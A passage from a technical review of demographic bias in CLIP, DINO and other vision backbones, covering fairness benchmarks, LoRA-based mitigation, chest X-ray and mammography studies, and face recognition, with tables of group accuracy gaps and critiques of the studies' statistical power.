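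A model's bias on the whole dataset poorly predicted its bias on most of these sets. Across the 29 models, the rank correlation between overall gender bias and gender bias on a set was 0.59 for watermarked pictures, but −0.01 for sport and −0.12 for guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on guitars.

The choice of images matters partly because opposite gaps can cancel out. Suppose a model finds the right caption for 80% of men and 60% of women in sports photographs, and for 60% of men and 80% of women in photographs of musicians. If the two sets are the same size and each contains equal numbers of men and women, the overall rate is 70% for each gender and the measured bias is zero. Adding more sports photographs would make the same model appear biased towards men. Some of the disagreement may also be sampling error, because a set could have as few as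 100 images.

Ramos and colleagues then chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They attached each one to the same language model through a small trained network called a connector, and measured bias in captioning and question answering. None of the 28 correlations between bias in CLIP and bias in the finished system was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 ($p = 0.06$), between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished system.

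With only ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But one correlation of 0.61 among 28 tests could also arise by chance.

Ramos and colleagues suggested that the connector makes different CLIP models behave alike because it has to fit them all to the same language model. The average similarity between the models' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after they trained the connector. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since small remaining differences could affect particular groups. The systems also shared training data and a language model, which may have added biases.

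The CLIP encoder stayed frozen, so this experiment doesn't test whether fine-tuning removes bias from CLIP. It does suggest that a developer can't choose the fairest captioning system by picking the CLIP model with the lowest bias score.

### How fair is ordinary training when it is well tuned?

A new mitigation method can look effective only because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the ordinary training they compared it with. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, addressed this problem with the NH-Fair benchmark. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 with ordinary training (ERM) and with 13 other methods.

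The benchmark has seven datasets. Four contain people, with the following tasks and groups:

- CelebA: recognising wavy hair, compared by gender.
- UTKFace: recognising gender, compared between white and non-white people.
- FairFace: predicting one of seven race labels, compared by gender.
- FACET: deciding whether a person's face is visible, compared by gender.

The others are Waterbirds, compared by background, and two sets of medical images.

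For each method and dataset, Tan and colleagues tried 100 to 200 combinations of settings, including the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and its learning rate. The whole benchmark took over 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. To choose the ERM model, they recorded the best accuracy $a_g^*$ that any candidate achieved for each group $g$, then picked the candidate $m$ closest to those values:

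$$\min_m \sqrt{\sum_g \big(a_g^* - a_g(m)\big)^2}$$

For the other methods, they looked for models that improved accuracy for both groups compared with this ERM model, and chose the one with the smallest gap. If there were none, they accepted a model that improved accuracy for the worse-served group but reduced it for the other. They reported averages over five runs.

The choice of optimizer affected group gaps more than batch size or network depth did on six of the seven datasets. Starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones raised overall accuracy, especially on small datasets, but did not consistently narrow the gaps. Larger ResNets and different amounts of weight decay, which discourages large weights, had no consistent benefit either.

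The table gives accuracy gaps in percentage points. The second column shows the range of gaps across four optimizers with ordinary training, from best to worst. RandAugment applies random changes, such as rotations, to the training images. FSCL pulls together embeddings of the same class from different groups, and GapReg adds a penalty for differences between groups. GroupDRO and DFR appeared in the previous section, but here GroupDRO is applied to the whole network.

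| Dataset | ERM, range over optimizers | ERM, chosen model | RandAugment | FSCL | GapReg | GroupDRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 6.76–7.89 | 6.76 | 6.80 | 7.35 | 5.90 | 6.31 | 6.74 |
| UTKFace | 2.26–3.59 | 2.26 | 2.34 | 2.10 | 1.91 | 2.44 | 2.63 |
| FairFace | 0.64–1.86 | 0.87 | 1.44 | 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.60 | 1.59 |
| FACET | 4.23–6.80 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 3.61 | 6.26 | 4.08 | 4.92 |
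| Waterbirds | 1.35–3.57 | 2.87 | 3.14 | 1.10 | 1.47 | 2.02 | 1.47 |

On CelebA, switching the optimizer changed the gap by 1.1 points, while the best mitigation method reduced it by 0.9. A researcher who compared a new method with badly tuned ERM could therefore mistake the effect of tuning for the effect of the method. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since gaps often varied by a point or more between runs of the same method.

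No method narrowed the gap on all five datasets. GapReg did best on CelebA, but it lowered accuracy for the worse-served group from 83.8% to 83.2% and widened the gaps on FairFace and FACET. LAFTR, which trains the backbone to stop a second network from predicting the group, did best on FACET. It cut the gap there to 2.82 points and raised accuracy for the worse-served group from 64.3% to 68.6%, but it widened the gaps on the other four datasets.

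Tan and colleagues recommended RandAugment because it did not require a trade-off between groups. It raised average accuracy on all seven datasets and never lowered the score of the worse-served group. But it narrowed the gap between groups on only two datasets, FACET and one of the medical sets, so the results do not fully support their claim that it consistently improves parity. On the other five, both groups generally improved, but the better-served group improved more.

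The accuracy gap greatly understates the disparity on Waterbirds. Tan and colleagues computed it by comparing all images over land with all images over water, so a model that fails on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water can have similar accuracy on both backgrounds. The chosen ERM model had a gap of only 2.87 points, but its accuracy on a given bird type differed between backgrounds by an average of 33.5 points. DFR reduced that average to 2.2 points.

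On CelebA, DFR left the corresponding gap between men and women at about 18 points. The contrast supports Tan and colleagues' warning that pasted backgrounds are easier to correct than differences between groups of people, and that success on Waterbirds can overstate how well a method works.

### A fine-tuned ResNet compared with untrained CLIP

NH-Fair also includes zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 and two methods for debiasing its embeddings, FairerCLIP and SFID. The table shows the CelebA results. The last two rows show Tan and colleagues' parity scores as differences. Their equalized odds measure averages the differences for people with and without wavy hair.

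| Measure on CelebA | Fine-tuned ResNet-18 | Zero-shot CLIP | FairerCLIP | CLIP with SFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 86.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 83.8% | 67.4% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Accuracy gap, points | 6.76 | 15.97 | 15.56 | 13.69 |
| Demographic parity difference, points | 32.8 | 18.7 | 18.9 | 6.8 |
| Equalized odds difference, points | 18.1 | 16.3 | 16.2 | 4.3 |

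CLIP's accuracy gap was more than twice as large as the ResNet's, and neither debiasing method came close to removing it. But the ResNet was trained on about 160,000 labelled CelebA faces, whereas CLIP was given only the prompts "a photo of a person with wavy hair" and "a photo of a person with non-wavy hair". The networks also differ in architecture and pre-training data. Researchers would have to fine-tune CLIP on the same faces, or at least fit a linear probe to its embeddings, to find out how much of the gap comes from its backbone.

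CLIP did better than the ResNet on the other two measures of disparity, and SFID improved both substantially. A model can have a small equalized odds difference and a large accuracy gap if it is better at recognising one answer than the other. Suppose it correctly labels 40% of people with wavy hair and 90% of people without it, regardless of gender. If 45% of women and 15% of men have wavy hair, its accuracy is 67.5% for women and 82.5% for men. The 15-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how common wavy hair is, so better recognition of wavy hair would correct it, but removing gender information from the embeddings can't.

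Zero-shot CLIP recognised gender on UTKFace more accurately than the ResNet (96.7% compared with 92.8%), with a smaller gap between white and non-white people (1.90 points compared with 2.26). Captions mention gender much more often than hair texture, so CLIP may need less extra training for this task.

### Changing only a small part of the backbone

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between freezing a backbone and fine-tuning all of it. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small correction made from two narrow matrices:

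$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

For a 768 × 768 matrix, full fine-tuning changes 589,824 weights. LoRA with rank $r = 8$ trains 12,288, about 2% as many.

In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) found no consistent sign that LoRA makes it harder for a model to learn about small groups, even though it adjusts fewer weights than full fine-tuning. When they classified UTKFace images by age and gender, LoRA was less fair than full fine-tuning with a base-size ViT but equally fair with a stronger vision model. Changing LoRA's rank made little difference.

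Developers can add a fairness term to LoRA. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the developer isn't allowed to see anyone's gender. A separate compliance officer trains a LoRA correction that predicts gender and shares only that correction. The developer then trains another correction for the task, with a penalty intended to keep it orthogonal to the gender correction. The published penalty formula appears to contain a misprint, because as written it would align the two corrections.

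With an ImageNet-trained ViT, this method reduced the gap between men and women in the share of bald people correctly identified from 43.3 to 1.7 percentage points, and accuracy rose slightly. But CelebA has very few bald women. The published rates imply that the model labelled only about half a dozen women in the test set as bald, so a few photographs could account for much of the change. The method had little effect on three other tasks, where the gaps were much smaller to begin with on most measures.

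### What about fine-tuning DINO?

Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and colleagues (2024), in *FairLoRA*, fine-tuned both CLIP and the original DINO, using LoRA and full fine-tuning. They also tested a penalty on uneven losses across classes. If $L_g$ is the average loss for class $g$ and $\bar{L}$ is the mean of these averages, the total loss is

$$L + \lambda\sum_g \left(L_g - \bar{L}\right)^2$$

The table shows the difference between land and water backgrounds in the true-positive rate on Waterbirds, in percentage points and averaged over three runs.

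| Backbone | LoRA | LoRA with penalty | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 43.9 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 47.9 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 |

For DINO, full fine-tuning produced a much larger disparity than LoRA and lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 83.1%. This is probably because full fine-tuning gives the network more freedom to learn the link between birds and backgrounds. The background was also easier to predict from the fully fine-tuned DINO than from the LoRA version. Here the fine-tuning data was probably the main source of the bias, and keeping most of the backbone unchanged limited its effect.

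The penalty had almost no effect on DINO, perhaps because the penalty balances the two bird types and not the backgrounds. Sukumaran and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on GeoDE, but their results table gives gaps between kinds of object, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning helped particular regions.

A limited search found no study that measures group gaps before and after fine-tuning DINOv2 or DINOv3. One reason may be that developers often use these models frozen. For example, Siméoni and colleagues kept DINOv3 frozen in some of their segmentation tests, while every competing system had a fine-tuned backbone. Results for the original DINO may not apply to the newer models, which learned from far more images and have different gaps before fine-tuning. A direct test would fine-tune DINOv2 and CLIP on the same images, once with the original group imbalance and once with the imbalance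 corrected, and compare each result with a linear probe on the frozen backbone.

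## Do the same patterns hold in medical imaging and face recognition?

The same patterns mostly hold in medical imaging and face recognition. Both CLIP and DINO backbones show gaps between groups in studies of chest X-rays, mammograms and faces, and neither family has consistently smaller gaps. Pre-training on medical images usually makes a backbone more accurate on such images, but its effect on the gaps is small and differs between studies. Two methods designed to make medical CLIP models fairer have had mixed results, and another team that repeated the experiment for one of them did not get the same result.

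### Does medical pre-training narrow the gaps?

*How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* (Khan, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) compared three backbones pre-trained on everyday photographs with three pre-trained on chest X-rays. None was a CLIP or DINO model. The researchers fully fine-tuned each network on 76,205 X-rays from Stanford's public CheXpert collection to recognise 14 findings. They resampled the test images so that each disease was equally common in every group.

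The table shows results for the combined predictions of each set of three models, and for one method, MAE, pre-trained on different X-ray collections. The gaps are differences in AUC, which is scaled here from 0 to 100.

| Pre-training | Average AUC | Sex gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, three models | 80.4 | 0.78 | 2.94 |
| X-rays, three models | 81.6 | 1.39 | 3.12 |
| MAE on ChestX-ray14 | 80.0 | 1.58 | 3.09 |
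| MAE on CheXpert | 81.0 | 1.49 | 2.85 |
| MAE on both | 81.4 | 1.29 | 2.82 |

The X-ray models were more accurate but had larger gaps. Longer pre-training on X-rays reduced the race gap from 3.56 after 200 passes over the data to 3.03 after 800.

The amount of data may explain part of the X-ray models' disadvantage. One was trained on about 340,000 images, roughly a quarter the size of ImageNet. But variety may matter more than quantity. Using all of CheXpert instead of 30% of it barely changed either gap, whereas adding ChestX-ray14, which comes from a different institution, reduced the sex gap from 1.49 to 1.29. These differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

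All six models did worse on women. The models pre-trained on X-rays tended to favour White and Asian patients, who make up 93% of the CheXpert patients in the study, while those pre-trained on photographs tended to favour Black patients. Balancing the fine-tuning data by race narrowed the gaps, but the photograph models still had smaller gaps in most comparisons. Khan and colleagues concluded that some of the disparity came from pre-training.

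Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, using 243,331 X-rays from another collection, MIMIC-CXR. They compared an ordinary supervised network with classifiers built on DINOv2, Google's CXR Foundation and RAD-DINO, a DINO-type model for chest X-rays. They measured underdiagnosis, which is how often a model reports "No Finding" for a patient who has a disease.

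The gap between Black and White patients was 7.1 percentage points for the supervised network, 8.5 for RAD-DINO and 6.6 for Google's model. The two medical backbones had gaps similar to DINOv2's, and sometimes smaller.

Better labels narrowed the race and age gaps for every type of model. When a large language model instead of a rule-based program extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, the three race gaps fell to 5.4, 6.8 and 5.4 points, and the age gaps shrank by 35–46%. If the new labels also replaced the old ones in the test set, some of this reduction could come from measuring the gaps more accurately.

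The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both results are compatible with medical pre-training having little effect on race gaps. In Khan and colleagues' study, the race gap differed by only 0.18 AUC points between the two types of pre-training. In Khosravi and colleagues' study, the race gaps for both medical backbones were within the supervised network's margin of error (5.5 to 8.8 points).

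The studies also used different metrics. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, while underdiagnosis also depends on the threshold for calling someone healthy. If a model ranks patients equally well in two groups but gives one group higher "No Finding" scores overall, the AUC gap is zero, but a shared threshold produces an underdiagnosis gap.

RAD-DINO is also a poor test of medical versus general pre-training, because its developers started from DINOv2's weights. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (Singla, Koos et al., 2025) compares frozen RAD-DINO and DINOv2 backbones with two new X-ray models trained from random weights. On CheXpert, the AUC was 81.8 for DINOv2, 84.0 for RAD-DINO, and 84.5 and 85.3 for the new models.

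Singla and colleagues described DINOv2 as the least biased by sex. They trained classifiers on men, on women or on both, and for DINOv2 this choice made no significant difference to accuracy on either sex. This test measures how much the training group matters, but not whether the model works equally well for men and women. They also ran their significance tests on 200 resampled scores per classifier, and with enough resamples, even trivial differences can look significant.

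### CLIP and DINO backbones under one protocol

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) fitted the same classifiers to three frozen backbones: DINOv2, RAD-DINO and BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-type model trained on 15 million captioned scientific images. The table shows how well linear classifiers diagnosed disease on CheXpert and how well linear probes recovered patients' age, race and sex. Scores are AUCs from 0 to 100, where 50 is chance.

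| Frozen backbone | Diagnosis | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 73.3 | 78 | 68 | 89 |
| DINOv2 | 71.4 | 85 | 76 | 98 |
| RAD-DINO | 77.2 | 90 | 78 | 100 |

Demographic attributes were easier to recover from DINOv2 than from BiomedCLIP, even though DINOv2 was trained on general images without captions. But ease of recovery doesn't show which backbone leads to fairer diagnoses. Age was easiest to recover from RAD-DINO, yet its underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 was smaller than BiomedCLIP's.

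Askari and Golnari then erased age, race and sex from the embeddings of BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO using LEACE, a linear method similar to the projections described earlier. They trained small neural networks as new classifiers on the edited embeddings. The next table shows the underdiagnosis gaps in percentage points before and after erasure. The comparison group is patients aged 60 to 80 in the first two rows and White patients in the third.

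| Group | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 → 5.4 | 13.6 → 10.1 |
| Aged 40 to 60 | 8.6 → 3.5 | 6.9 → 5.1 |
| Black patients | 9.5 → 4.4 | 10.6 → 9.6 |

Erasure lowered the diagnosis AUC by about 2 points for BiomedCLIP and 1 for RAD-DINO. *FairSplit* left open whether a disparity returns when a developer later trains a flexible classifier on debiased embeddings. Here, most of the age disparity did not return for BiomedCLIP, but most of it remained for RAD-DINO. This fits the amount of age information left after erasure, since a small neural network recovered age with an AUC of 56 from BiomedCLIP's embeddings and 69 from RAD-DINO's. The network could still identify sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's embeddings.

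These results have several weaknesses. The reduction in BiomedCLIP's race gap was not statistically significant, and its gap for patients over 80 went from 2.7 points in their favour to 3.5 against them. LEACE used the test patients' records to find what to erase, which a hospital couldn't do for future patients. RAD-DINO had seen CheXpert images during pre-training.

Askari and Golnari describe the fairness results on a second collection, NIH ChestX-ray14, as different from those on CheXpert, but part of the difference comes from the choice of comparison group. On NIH, the models missed disease less often in patients aged 60 to 80 than in those aged 40 to 60, by 5.7 to 9.8 points. The gap on CheXpert, where the older group was the baseline, was in the same direction and of similar size.

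*Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*, by Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues, includes both original CLIP and DINOv2. The study fitted linear probes to frozen backbones using ten mammogram datasets from countries including the United States, Vietnam, Egypt and Lebanon. The groups compared here are the datasets. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines how many cases a model finds with how often its positive predictions are right, followed by the standard deviation across datasets. A smaller standard deviation means more even performance.

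| Frozen backbone | Breast density, ordinary training | Breast density, GroupDRO | Diagnosis, ordinary training | Diagnosis, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MammoCLIP | 0.59 ± 0.17 | 0.66 ± 0.08 | 0.65 ± 0.14 | 0.57 ± 0.14 |
| CLIP | 0.50 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.14 | 0.47 ± 0.16 |
| DINOv2 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.56 ± 0.08 | 0.57 ± 0.16 | 0.54 ± 0.16 |

CLIP and DINOv2 performed almost identically. MammoCLIP, which was trained on mammograms, was more accurate than either, but its accuracy was no more consistent across datasets. For breast density, GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the worst results, roughly halved the spread in scores across datasets with all three backbones and also raised average scores. For diagnosis, it lowered scores without reducing the spread. Germani and colleagues suggest that this is because the datasets don't all include the same diagnoses,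 and one has no benign cases.

Pooling the datasets helped much more than choosing between CLIP and DINOv2. Diagnosis classifiers trained on a single dataset scored 0.61 with CLIP and 0.62 with DINOv2 on test images from the same dataset, but only 0.24 and 0.32 on images from the other datasets.

### Age gaps and chest drains in CLIP-type X-ray models

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six CLIP-type models trained on X-rays and medical reports. The models classified images zero-shot, using pairs of texts such as "Chest Pneumonia" and "Chest No Findings". Accuracy varied with age, while the gaps by sex and race were generally smaller. Results for Asian patients were often unusually high or low, but the data included few Asian patients with each disease.

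The models also relied on a spurious correlation between chest drains and pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a drain, which is visible on an X-ray. Five of the six models recognised pneumothorax better when a drain was present, scoring 0.09 to 0.30 higher on a precision–recall measure where random guessing scores 0. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, was no better than chance at recognising pneumothorax in the main test, so the absence of a drain could hardly lower its score. Relying on drains makes a model least reliable for untreated patients, who benefit most from a diagnosis.

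A two-dimensional plot of the embeddings showed no separation by sex, race or age. Small neural networks could still predict all three, with AUCs of 86–97 for sex, 67–80 for race and 77–84 for age. The differences between groups were spread over many dimensions, as the results for CLIP-clip had suggested.

In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-ray Image Classification*, Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning affects these models. They selected about 1,200 NIH images covering six diseases, with nearly equal numbers of younger and older men and women. Full fine-tuning improved accuracy but generally widened the age and gender gaps in every model except GLoRIA. MedCLIP's equalized odds difference by gender rose from 2.3 to 6.8 points, while GLoRIA's fell from 2.9 to 1.4.

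The increase in most models is weak evidence that fine-tuning itself causes unfairness. The test split had about 20 images per gender for each disease, so about ten changed predictions could shift the equalized odds difference as much as it shifted for MedCLIP. The original CLIP is also not a valid example, because Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to fine-tune it and used a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet instead.

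Khan and colleagues found the opposite effect. When they fine-tuned whole networks instead of only training linear probes, the sex gap fell from 1.56 to 1.08 for MoCo v3 and from 2.59 to 0.92 for MAE, and the race gaps also narrowed. They had about 90 times as many training images as Sun and colleagues, which fits the earlier finding that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the amount of data. The baselines also differed, since Sun and colleagues compared fine-tuning with zero-shot classification instead of linear probes.

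### FairCLIP and its reproduction

Luo and colleagues introduced FairCLIP in 2024 to reduce disparities in detecting glaucoma, an eye disease. It fine-tunes CLIP on pairs of eye scans and clinical notes. For each patient, the program calculates the similarity between the scan and the patient's own note. If $D$ is the distribution of these similarities for all patients and $D_\alpha$ is the distribution for group $\alpha$, the loss is

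$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda\sum_{\alpha} d(D, D_\alpha)$$

Here $d$ is the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. If scans of Hispanic patients match their notes less closely than other patients' scans do, the penalty moves the two distributions closer together.

In *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments and confirmed that linear probes on CLIP work better for some groups. The AUC was 80.1 for men and 73.5 for women, and 80.1 for Asian patients and 73.4 for Black patients. They found only weak support for the claim that ordinary fine-tuning reduces such biases, because results varied widely between runs.

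Bakker and colleagues could not confirm that FairCLIP improves fairness or accuracy. They also found that the official code differed from the published method in how it calculated the similarities, rescaled them within each group, and used the test set to choose the best model. They corrected the model selection and ran the official code, then wrote a version that followed the paper. The table gives averages over three runs for ordinary fine-tuning, the official code, and the rewritten version, in that order.

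| Attribute | AUC | Equalized odds difference, points |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 70.1 / 66.3 / 59.5 | 12.1 / 14.9 / 12.8 |
| Gender | 70.1 / 65.7 / 70.0 | 6.2 / 9.4 / 3.4 |
| Ethnicity | 70.1 / 65.3 / 62.2 | 16.1 / 11.4 / 8.6 |
| Language | 70.1 / 64.2 / 71.0 | 17.4 / 9.3 / 14.4 |

The official code lowered AUC for all four attributes and widened the disparity for two of them. The rewritten version looks promising for gender, but its standard deviation was 4.4 points, larger than the average. The improvements for ethnicity and language are also uncertain, because more than 95% of patients were in the largest group for each. FairCLIP changed the results only slightly for gender recognition on FairFace.

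With the official code, the penalty worked as intended, reducing the average distance between Black patients and the whole population from about 12,000 after ordinary fine-tuning to 31. But reducing this distance need not reduce the diagnostic gap. Two groups could have identical distributions of similarity between scans and their notes even if the model separated healthy from diseased eyes well in one group and badly in the other.

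### Adversarial training in AdFair-CLIP

Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *AdFair-CLIP*, tried to remove group information from the features of X-ray models. During training, a second network called a discriminator tries to predict race or gender from the image and text features. The encoders learn to match X-rays with reports while making the discriminator fail:

$$\min_{\text{encoders}}\;\max_{\text{discriminator}}\; L_{\text{CLIP}} - \alpha\, L_{\text{group}}$$

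$L_{\text{group}}$ is the discriminator's error, weighted so that small groups count as much as large ones. The value of $\alpha$ was 0.3. The discriminator takes as input the encoders' features before they are projected into CLIP's shared space, which avoids UOW's weakness of acting only on a projection head's output.

The table shows zero-shot results for models trained on CheXpert Plus, a version of CheXpert with radiology reports. DebiasCLIP is the prompt-array method described earlier.

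| Method | Accuracy, race version | Equalized odds difference, race | Accuracy, gender version | Equalized odds difference, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.8% | 15.8 | 57.8% | 11.6 |
| FairCLIP | 60.9% | 9.0 | 58.3% | 10.3 |
| DebiasCLIP | 59.3% | 9.7 | 56.0% | 10.0 |
| AdFair-CLIP | 60.9% | 6.0 | 58.8% | 8.7 |

The benefit carried over to the image encoder. When Yi and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on 10% of the labelled data, the difference by race was 8.7 points, compared with 16.1 for ordinary CLIP. The advantage was smaller when they pre-trained on MIMIC-CXR and fitted the classifier to CheXpert Plus. The difference by race was then 8.2 points, compared with 11.7 for ordinary CLIP, and the difference by gender was 9.0, compared with 10.6.

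The test set had 450 images, about 30 for each combination of disease and race. One image can therefore change a group's true-positive rate for a disease by more than three points, so the ranking of AdFair-CLIP and FairCLIP is uncertain. The improvement over ordinary CLIP is more convincing for race than for gender because it is larger and appears in all three settings.

FairCLIP improved both accuracy and fairness here but not in the reproduction. The larger training set may have helped, since Bakker and colleagues had only 7,000 training scans. The disease, type of image and training settings also differed. Results also varied within another glaucoma study, *FairEnc* (2026). A reweighted version of CLIP called JTT had a lower worst-group F1 score by gender than ordinary CLIP in one set of tests (63.0 compared with 65.8) but a higher one in another (69.2 compared with 67.6).

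### Face recognition

Face recognition systems decide whether two photographs show the same person. *FRoundation* (Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros, 2025) tested CLIP and DINOv2 on this task before and after fine-tuning with LoRA. Without fine-tuning, the ViT-L version of CLIP averaged 86.4% accuracy on five standard tests and that of DINOv2 averaged 66.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The blurred faces in DINOv2's training images probably explain much of this difference.

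Fine-tuning on the 4 million face images in WebFace4M left little difference between the models. DINOv2 reached 96.03% and CLIP 95.59%, while a ViT-L trained from scratch on the same images reached 95.65%. Pre-training helped much more when there were fewer faces to train on. With the 500,000 images in CASIA-WebFace, both pre-trained backbones averaged 94.3%, compared with 87.4% for the network trained from scratch.

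Chettaoui and colleagues measured demographic gaps with Racial Faces in the Wild, a dataset of faces sorted into four groups. The table shows the ViT-L models' accuracy in each group, the gap between groups, and the ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate.

| Training faces | Model | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | From scratch | 71.9% | 73.5% | 81.1% | 74.2% | 9.2 | 1.5 |
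| CASIA-WebFace | DINOv2 | 86.0% | 84.0% | 93.2% | 86.7% | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| CASIA-WebFace | CLIP | 84.7% | 84.5% | 92.6% | 85.0% | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| WebFace4M | From scratch | 93.4% | 92.3% | 96.3% | 93.3% | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| WebFace4M | DINOv2 | 92.9% | 91.8% | 96.0% | 93.4% | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| WebFace4M | CLIP | 90.4% | 90.3% | 94.7% | 90.9% | 4.5 | 1.8 |

Every model was most accurate on Caucasian faces. The training data is a likely cause, since 84.5% of the people in CASIA-WebFace are Caucasian and most of those in WebFace4M are too.

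Chettaoui and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 are slightly more biased than models trained from scratch, especially with the smaller dataset, CASIA-WebFace. That conclusion depends on the model size and the measure of bias. Among ViT-L models trained on CASIA-WebFace, the pre-trained backbones had higher error ratios than the network trained from scratch, but their gaps between groups were no larger. With WebFace4M, the pre-trained backbones had slightly larger gaps and lower error ratios.

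The face dataset had a much clearer effect than the backbone. Before fine-tuning, DINOv2's gap was 9.0 points. Fine-tuning on CASIA-WebFace raised accuracy by about 20 points or more in every group but left the gap almost unchanged, while fine-tuning on WebFace4M cut it to 4.2 points.
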